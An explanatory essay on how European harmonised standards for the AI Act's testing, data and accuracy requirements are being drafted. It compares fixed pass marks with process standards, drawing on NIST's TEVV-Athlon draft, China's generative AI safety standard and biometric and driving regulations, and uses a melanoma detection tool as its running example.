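Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. This includes testing the system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The melanoma developer must therefore choose its measures and limits in advance, but the Act doesn't say what they should be.

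Article 10 covers training, validation and test data. As Davenport sets out, datasets must be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative", as complete as possible and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Where the purpose requires it, they must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. Providers must look for gaps in the data and for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If a system doesn't learn from data, these rules apply only to the data used to test it.

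Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy and how they measured it. "Accuracy" here is broader than the share of correct answers, so sensitivity and specificity would be suitable measures for the melanoma tool.

### From a request to a presumption

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, and it updated the request in June 2025. The Commission lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. By October 2026 it had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Following the EU's code of practice for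 those models doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

When CEN and CENELEC publish a requested standard, the Commission compares it with the Act and the request. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins only after that citation. An annex shows which clauses of the standard correspond to which legal requirements, and the presumption covers only those requirements.

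Citing a standard mainly shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a national authority doubts that the melanoma developer's training data is good enough. If the developer followed a cited data standard, the authority has to prove that the data still breaks Article 10. Otherwise, the developer has to convince the authority that its own method satisfies the law. The European Parliament or a member state can also object that a cited standard falls short of the Act, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

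The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says in a 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, that a document containing only guidance can't give a presumption of conformity with the Act. It also warns against long lists of requirements that are too abstract to check.

### The drafts on testing and data

Six documents bear most directly on testing and data. By late October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of them.

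| Document | Subject | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July; cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management, the subject of Article 9 | Draft dated May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets (Article 10) | In development; no public draft on the German project page in August |
| prEN 18283 | Bias (Article 10) | In development |
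| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy (Article 15) | In development since August |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness (Article 15) | In development since August |

EN 18286 came out in July, without the "prEN" prefix that marks a draft European standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard mainly supports Article 17, on quality management, so providers still have no cited standard for the core requirements on testing, data and accuracy.

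CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the version that went out for comment, defines quality as meeting legal requirements. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also includes customers' expectations. The draft has clauses on verification and validation, data management, changes to a system and monitoring after sale. It suggests checking how well a provider controls risks to fundamental rights by consulting people who might be affected, testing in real conditions or asking independent experts to review the system. It has no normative references (other documents that a provider must follow to conform), so a provider could conform without using any particular standard for data or accuracy.

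The drafters finished a risk management text for Article 9 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public Enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the draft from May 2026.

The dataset draft, prEN 18284, is the most relevant to the melanoma photographs. CEN/CENELEC began the project in September 2024. Its scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, includes metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. According to Davenport's outline, the June 2025 text had separate sections on raw data and on annotations, followed by others on releasing, maintaining and retiring a dataset. A section on using datasets covered the "semantic independence" of test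 data. If this means that test items must differ from training items in meaning as well as wording, checking for it could catch the reworded benchmark questions that ordinary searches miss.

The outline referred readers to the cybersecurity draft for poisoned data and to prEN 18283 for removing bias. A provider may therefore need three standards to prepare one dataset, and the committee has to keep all three consistent while still writing them. In June 2025 the bias draft had a section on measures of bias, but Davenport marked it "help welcomed".

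The drafts on accuracy and robustness started last. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the accuracy project, more than three years after the Commission's first request. DIN gives the same date for robustness. The committee had worked on these subjects before, and DIN still lists part 2 of the series as "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract for that part now describes a standard on transparency. The committee seems to have moved accuracy and robustness into parts of their own. The draft on logging, another part of the series, is further ahead and entered its Enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

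StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* explains that the accuracy draft is meant to apply to every sector. The draft is therefore unlikely to set a minimum sensitivity for melanoma. A separate draft on evaluating computer vision, prEN 18281, may be more useful to the melanoma developer. Portail Qualité listed it as in development in July 2026.

### Missed deadlines and new dates

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline that August. According to the JRC, committee members often struggled to agree on which new projects to start and what each should cover. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to form a small group of experts already active in its work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

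The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The later date would probably apply to the melanoma tool. EN 18286 took about a year to go from Enquiry, in October 2025, to citation. At that pace, a data standard would have to enter Enquiry in December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by December 2027, and providers would have no time to apply it. The melanoma developer would have eight more months, but the accuracy and robustness drafts are also further from completion.

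If a standard isn't ready, the legal requirement still applies, and providers have to work out for themselves how to meet it. Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" if the standards bodies don't deliver the standards. These would give a similar presumption of conformity, but Commission officials would have to solve the problems that have delayed the committee.

### Three phrases and what could replace them

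The drafters' hardest task is replacing the Act's general phrases with requirements that a second person can check. The wording suggested below is invented and doesn't come from the drafts.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Hardly any large dataset could have met this requirement, and the final text changed "representative" to "sufficiently representative". A drafter could replace that phrase with: "The provider shall name the intended population, list the groups exposed to each identified risk, and test the system on at least 184 positive cases from each group."

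Anyone with access to the test data could check this. But if a cancer has only 50 new cases a year in a whole country, the provider would need almost four years to collect 184, even if every patient took part and there was only one group. Unlike a fixed number, the word "sufficiently" leaves room for rare cancers. The drafter could let providers calculate the number from the errors they are prepared to accept, but a provider that accepts large errors would need very few cases. Any list of groups also leaves somebody out. For example, a provider could meet the requirement for every skin type without testing the tool on any patients with tattoos.

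For "to the best extent possible, free of errors", a drafter could set a maximum share of wrong labels and say how to estimate it. One method comes from ecologists, who use it to count fish. Two specialists separately check all 10,000 training labels. The first finds 240 errors and the second finds 225, and 180 of these are on both lists. The estimated total is

240 × 225 / 180 = 300.

Together they have found 285 different errors (240 + 225 − 180), so about 15 remain, or 0.15 per cent of the labels. The standard could require the provider to correct the errors it finds and continue checking until this estimate is below 0.2 per cent.

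The method assumes that the second specialist is at least as likely to find the errors the first one missed as any others. If both overlook the same unusual melanomas, more than 15 errors will remain. The limit also gives every error the same weight, so a dataset could pass even if all ten melanomas on the soles of the feet were mislabelled. Finally, the legal phrase requires the best that is possible, but the limit is fixed. A provider that could easily correct the last 15 labels would no longer have to, while a provider working on a disease that specialists often disagree about might never reach 0.2 per cent.

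The phrase "appropriate level of accuracy" is even harder, because the right level depends on the use. The JRC accepts that a standard may be unable to prescribe measures and thresholds for every high-risk system, so it wants general requirements that make providers show why their choices are appropriate. For the melanoma tool, a drafter might write: "The provider shall choose a measure for each serious harm in its risk assessment, set a minimum before testing, and justify that minimum by comparing it with current practice."

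Suppose general practitioners working without the tool refer 70 per cent of melanoma patients to a specialist. One developer could justify a minimum sensitivity of 0.80 as an improvement on current practice. Another could choose 0.90 because a rival tool already achieves it. An assessor could confirm that both had followed the procedure, but patients would get very different protection. If the drafter wrote 0.90 into the standard, both developers would have to meet the same minimum, but that number would stay fixed until the committee revised it, even if better tools had already raised what counts as "appropriate".

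The Act's wording remains in force whatever the standard contains. An authority could still argue that a tool with a sensitivity of 0.80 isn't accurate enough, although it would have to prove this if the developer had followed a cited standard.

### Why Europe didn't simply reuse the international standards

SC 42 had already published standards on many of the ten subjects. In 2023 the JRC's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that the international standards under consideration partially covered the Act's requirements and that planned European standards would fill many of the gaps.

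The JRC's 2024 brief is more critical. It mainly objects that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". If few of the melanoma developer's customers have patients with very dark skin, poor results for that group may hardly threaten the company's sales, so a manager could rank the risk low even though a missed melanoma could be fatal for the patient.

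The JRC also points out that international standards often focus on the organisation, while the Act regulates products, and that these standards don't cover many modern systems, including generative AI. It wants providers to choose measures for their data according to the risks they have identified, and to keep evidence that these measures work. In its view, existing ISO/IEC standards don't cover this link between data and risks to people.

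Bitkom (2025), Germany's digital industry association, argued that JTC 21 should build on existing standards instead of defining special quality or risk management for AI. It proposed using ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 for quality, and ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 for risk. Companies could then meet the technical requirements within their existing procedures, which would keep extra work to the necessary minimum.

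The two positions overlap. The JRC thinks new standards could refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, and both sides want to use ISO's general documents on conformity assessment. Bitkom is right that duplication is costly, since a maker of medical devices may already have a quality system under ISO 13485. But a familiar procedure doesn't help if it ranks risks by how much they could harm the company. The Enquiry draft of EN 18286 falls between the two positions. It lets companies add its requirements to an existing quality system and includes annexes comparing it with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, but its goal is compliance with the Act.

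Europe has also adopted some international standards without changes, including Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality. National standards bodies must then withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, but the adopted text is harmonised only if CEN and CENELEC adopted it in response to a Commission request. Even then, it gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it.

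A supplier that advertises "conforms to EN ISO/IEC 5259-2" has therefore not shown that its data satisfies Article 10. The melanoma developer can include results from the Part 2 formulas in its evidence, but it would have to explain why they are good enough. The formulas could gain more legal weight if prEN 18284 required providers to use them and the Commission then cited that standard.

### Who should decide?

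A committee that chooses a threshold or a list of groups may also be deciding how well the law protects people's rights. If the bias standard required providers to compare results by sex and ethnic origin but not disability, many would probably never check whether their hiring software unfairly rejects disabled applicants. Most people would have no way to find out who had argued for the shorter list.

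Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, has made this argument since early 2025. One of its concerns was that JTC 21 had held a plenary meeting in a Microsoft office in Dublin. The European Commission (2025) answered that the national standards body hosting a meeting chooses the venue, and that the next plenary took place at a university in Bath. In May 2025 the group asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that it didn't hold the affiliations or receive the agendas and minutes directly.

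The group complained to the European Ombudsman that July. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and that the rules for law-making should apply because harmonised standards are part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support part of this argument. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. But the Court has not decided whether that interest extends to minutes and lists of participants, as European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning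 how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

In its reply to the inquiry, the European Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content.

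CEN-CENELEC argues that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small companies, academics and non-governmental organisations. A task group on inclusiveness runs workshops and surveys. CEN-CENELEC also says that working groups see each draft before the public Enquiry, when anyone with an interest can comment.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced this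 on 27 November as a request for more transparency, which doesn't bind the Commission or the standards bodies.

The public Enquiry is a safeguard, but it comes after the drafters have made most of their choices. It is weaker under the accelerated procedure, which lets CEN and CENELEC leave comments for the next edition. Engineers from rival companies may speak more freely about failures if nobody publishes their words, which is a reason to keep some discussions private but not to keep their employers' names secret. Outsiders need those names to check Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that large companies dominate the committee, and to see how far the wide participation that CEN-CENELEC describes extends to the people who write the drafts. CEN and CENELEC could publish the affiliations, a short explanation of each important threshold, and the alternatives the committee rejected, without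 publishing who said what.

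## Should a standard set a pass mark or only prescribe a process?

A standard for melanoma detection tools can set a pass mark, such as a minimum sensitivity of 0.90, or it can prescribe a process by requiring each developer to choose a minimum and justify it. NIST has mostly prescribed processes in its recent drafts on testing, while China has put numbers into its rules for chatbots and other generative AI services.

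### The case for process

AI changes faster than committees can write standards. If a committee had started work on a pass mark for SWE-bench Verified when the benchmark came out in August 2024, ISO/IEC's 36-month limit would have given it until August 2027. OpenAI declared the benchmark no longer useful halfway through that period. In its testing outline, NIST says it won't prescribe methods because the field is developing too rapidly for a specific, technical standard. Its planned draft will instead offer a framework for choosing methods, with an appendix listing common ones.

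Uses of AI also differ too much for a single pass mark. In its 2021 draft planning document, *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation*, NIST rejected a single meaningful measure for all AI. It had by then run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, but did not expect to cover every application individually. A sensitivity of 0.90 might be acceptable for a tool that advises doctors but far too low for one that sends patients home without seeing a doctor.

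A fixed pass mark can also distort what developers do. Goodhart's law holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it their target. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by European Commission researchers, includes the gaming of results among the flaws of current benchmarks. Volkswagen gamed emissions tests by programming diesel cars to recognise a test and cut their pollution only while it lasted. Even an honest developer has less reason to spend money on finding the remaining melanomas once its tool has reached 0.90.

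Many companies prefer flexible standards too. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) argues in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* that voluntary standards can keep up with technological change while still holding companies accountable. A process may also be quicker to agree on than a set of limits for hundreds of uses. Speed matters because people involved in AI standards have repeatedly told NIST that they need some standards as soon as possible (Dunietz, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*).

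### How a TEVV-Athlon works

NIST's most developed version of this approach is a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026). It presents a four-stage method that an organisation uses to build its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation). The stage names below come from Marks (2026), *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. The examples show how a clinic might apply the stages to its referral assistant.

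| Stage | Example for the referral assistant |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | The clinic wants to save receptionists' time without sending letters to the wrong patients |
| Define and construct | It decides to measure hours saved and misdirected letters, and writes 300 test bookings |
| Apply and measure | It runs the bookings, then tries the assistant for a month with a receptionist checking every letter |
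| Synthesise and interrogate | It compares the two sets of results, asks what they leave out and decides how to use the assistant |

In NIST's vocabulary, Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the clinic, the month's trial might be an Event, a program that compares names and addresses might be a Tool, and "letters reach the right patient" might be a Block. NIST intends the method to work for simple classifiers, language models and agents. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all tests". NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

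Marks reports that the draft includes a warning about Goodhart's law and recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions. He would not rely on a result without knowing what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose its measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what it didn't test, none of which a pass mark alone shows.

### The case for pass marks

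Marks, who has spent much of his career on technology risk assessments, also warns that organisations can become very good at showing they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk. He says this to support NIST's flexible approach, but it also applies to process standards. Following the method doesn't commit the clinic to any maximum error rate, so it could work through all four stages, find that the assistant sends one letter in 50 to the wrong patient, discuss the result carefully and carry on using it.

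Custom assessments are also hard to compare. If 20 hospitals each design their own, the assistant's developer may have to go through 20 different tests, and a twenty-first hospital can't tell from the results whether a rival product is better. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) treats standardised tools and metrics as essential for consistent assessments that people will accept.

A small company has a further reason to want a number. If the standard sets a minimum sensitivity and a fixed test, the company knows before it starts how many melanomas it has to collect and what result it needs. If the standard tells it to choose an "appropriate" minimum, it has to pay someone to write a justification and can't be sure that an assessor will accept it. A large competitor has lawyers and statisticians for this. Even with a pass mark, though, photographing 10,000 lesions takes a bigger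 share of a small company's budget than of a large one's.

A published number also makes the compromise visible. Patients' groups can object to a minimum sensitivity of 0.90 because it allows a tool to miss one melanoma in ten, but they would find it harder to object if each developer chose the value privately.

Goodhart's law is a weaker objection to a pass mark when the test closely resembles the goal. If a tool is meant to find melanomas in ordinary patients, and each test uses new patients, then training it to pass the test also trains it for the job patients need it to do. The objection is much stronger when a multiple-choice exam stands in for "medical knowledge", because a model can improve its score without becoming more useful to a doctor. A committee should therefore be more willing to set a pass mark when it can measure the harm directly and replace the test cases.

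### China's numbers

China's TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* as a technical document in February 2024. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, the document supports the security assessment in Article 17 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI. The same sample sizes and pass marks are now in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

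| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Status of the pass mark in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not specified | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | Requirement |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | Reference method |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | Reference method |
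| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | Requirement |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | Reference method |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused | Reference method |

All these pass marks were requirements in the 2024 document. The 2025 standard keeps only two of them in its main text and moves the others to an annex "for reference". It also specifies human review of 4,000 items from each type of data, so a provider that trains on text, images, audio and video would have 16,000 items to review.

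An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of what the standard calls socialist core values, such as inciting separatism or harming the national image, and nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 include breaches of copyright and privacy. The test bank should contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. Providers should update the bank at least once a month.

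For the training data, a sample of 4,000 gives a precise result. If 96 per cent of the items are acceptable, the 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000) = 0.006,

or about 0.6 percentage points. To pass, the sample can contain no more than 160 unacceptable items. A dataset with 4.5 per cent unacceptable items would pass only about 7 per cent of the time, and one with 3.5 per cent would fail only about 4 per cent of the time.

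The limit is lenient for a large dataset. A dataset of one billion items could contain 40 million unacceptable ones, or 4 per cent, and still pass the manual check about half the time. The software check is probably stricter, since it allows only 2 per cent. Assuming no false alarms, the same dataset could pass only if the software missed at least half of the unacceptable items. If the software caught them all, the limit would be about 20 million. Both figures are far above the few hundred documents that can poison a model, which samples of this kind can't reliably detect.

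The 2024 document also requires providers to filter out *all* illegal and unhealthy information from their training data. No provider could prove that it had done this for a billion items. The pass marks turn this requirement into one that an assessor can check, as European drafters are trying to do with "free of errors". But the document gives no reason for choosing 96 per cent instead of 95 or 99.

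The pass mark for answers doesn't show how a model's performance varies between risks. If a risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could give unacceptable answers to all the questions on three such risks, about 75 in total, and still pass if it made no more than 25 other mistakes. A minimum score for each risk would prevent this, though 25 questions are too few to measure performance on a risk precisely.

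The two limits on refusals are better designed, because a chatbot that refused every question would meet the first and fail the second, just as a melanoma tool that flagged everything would fail a minimum specificity requirement. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

The standard also shows how a pass mark can encourage providers to train models to the test. It suggests that providers build a bank of risky questions, use it to optimise the model and then retest the model. The bank for the final assessment has a different name, but the clause on building it doesn't exclude questions already used for training. Monthly updates help only if the provider tests the model on the new questions before training on them.

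Two assessors could also count differently despite the precise decision rule, because the list of risks includes vague entries such as "violation of business ethics". The standard sets no number for the accuracy of a chatbot's answers and only requires "technical measures" to improve it. Most of its other clauses concern process too, such as training annotators and having a second person review their work.

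Under the 2024 document, providers can assess themselves, but at least three senior people must sign the report. A provider that uses different measures must record "does not conform", but can submit proof that those measures are equally effective. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group that translated the Standardization Administration of China's 2025 standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

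### Where other fields agreed on a number

Biometric login is well suited to a pass mark. NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, written for US government online services, limit the false match rate, which is how often a system mistakes one person's face or fingerprint for another's. The 2017 edition set the limit at one in 1,000, and the 2025 edition lowered it to one in 10,000.

This number was possible partly because the right answer is rarely in dispute, since two fingerprints either come from the same person or they don't. Test cases are also easy to produce, as fingerprints from 250 people form 31,125 different pairs. By the rule of three, about 30,000 independent comparisons without a false match would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. Pairs that share a person aren't fully independent, so a careful tester would recruit more people. NIST's experience also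 helped, because it has evaluated fingerprint systems since the late 1960s.

The acceptable false match rate also depends on the system's other safeguards. At one false match in 10,000, a stranger who gets five attempts has at most about a 0.05 per cent chance of getting in. The guidelines also require a second factor, such as the user's phone, which the stranger would have to steal. The false match rate doesn't cover attacks that use a photograph or a mask, which need a separate test. It can also vary between demographic groups, as NIST has measured for face recognition.

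In automated driving, physics supplied part of the answer. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. If a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision when the time to collision is greater than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time needed if the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for a short delay. With a difference of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. If the other car cuts in closer than that, a crash doesn't by itself mean that the system fails.

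The committee could write this formula because it had narrowed the task to roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. Nobody has a similar formula for a child who might run out from behind a parked van. Even for motorways, authorities applying the regulation also examine how the manufacturer manages safety, because no list of manoeuvres covers everything that can happen.

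### Between a number and a process

A standard can fix the test method and require developers to publish their results, but set no pass mark. Carmakers already declare fuel consumption this way. For the melanoma tool, every developer would report sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, on new patients recruited by an independent laboratory. The EU's AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy, but their figures will be comparable only if they use the same method.

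NIST's AITE programme, which uses sequestered test data, has some elements of such a scheme. Its first tests cover image analysis by models that handle both pictures and text (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). A declared result helps a hospital that knows what it needs and can compare products, but it does little for a patient who has no say in which tool the doctor uses. Declared results therefore can't replace a pass mark where a failure could kill someone.

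Limits can also vary with the sector or the level of risk. Richards asks NIST for a standard classification of severity and risk, with examples for each sector. He wants companies to use it to decide which problems to deal with first, but a committee could also attach pass marks to its levels. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, already sets numerical limits for four levels. At the highest level, a system that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

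Confirming a failure rate this low with 95 per cent confidence would require running a single system for about 34,000 years without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate for hardware from data on its components. Software faults don't follow such rates, so for software the standard prescribes development methods that become stricter at each level. Committees writing AI standards could do the same, setting numerical limits for failures that testers can count and process requirements for those too rare to appear in a test.

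A third possibility is to compare the system with current practice. UN Regulation No. 157 refers to a competent and careful human driver, and its guidance models that driver's reaction time and braking. A melanoma standard could require a tool to find at least as many melanomas as general practitioners find in the same patients, with no more false alarms. The pass mark would then rise if general practitioners improved.

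The choice of comparison affects how demanding the pass mark is. A tool could beat the average general practitioner and still be much worse than a skin specialist. If doctors miss more melanomas on dark skin, a tool could match them in every group and still miss more on dark skin. If doctors come to rely on the tool and lose some skill, the pass mark will fall. Comparing each new tool with the last one can also lower standards. If each may be 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predecessor, five generations could take sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80. The standard should therefore combine the comparison with a fixed minimum for every group.

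Finally, a limit can have an expiry date. ISO reviews its International Standards at least every five years, but a committee can confirm an old limit without new evidence. China replaced its 2024 document after 14 months and kept the same pass marks. NIST took eight years to tighten its limit on false matches. An expiry date would force the committee to decide whether to renew the limit, particularly if it had to publish recent test results first. Keeping the limit in a short annex, separate from the test method, would make it quicker to revise.

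The standard has to specify what happens if the committee misses the review date. If the limit lapses, companies that dislike it have a reason to delay the review, so the old limit should stay in force until the committee agrees on a new one. The standard also needs a rule for tools already in use. If the minimum rises from 0.90 to 0.93, a clinic could keep its current version for a fixed period, while the developer would have to meet the new minimum before selling an update.
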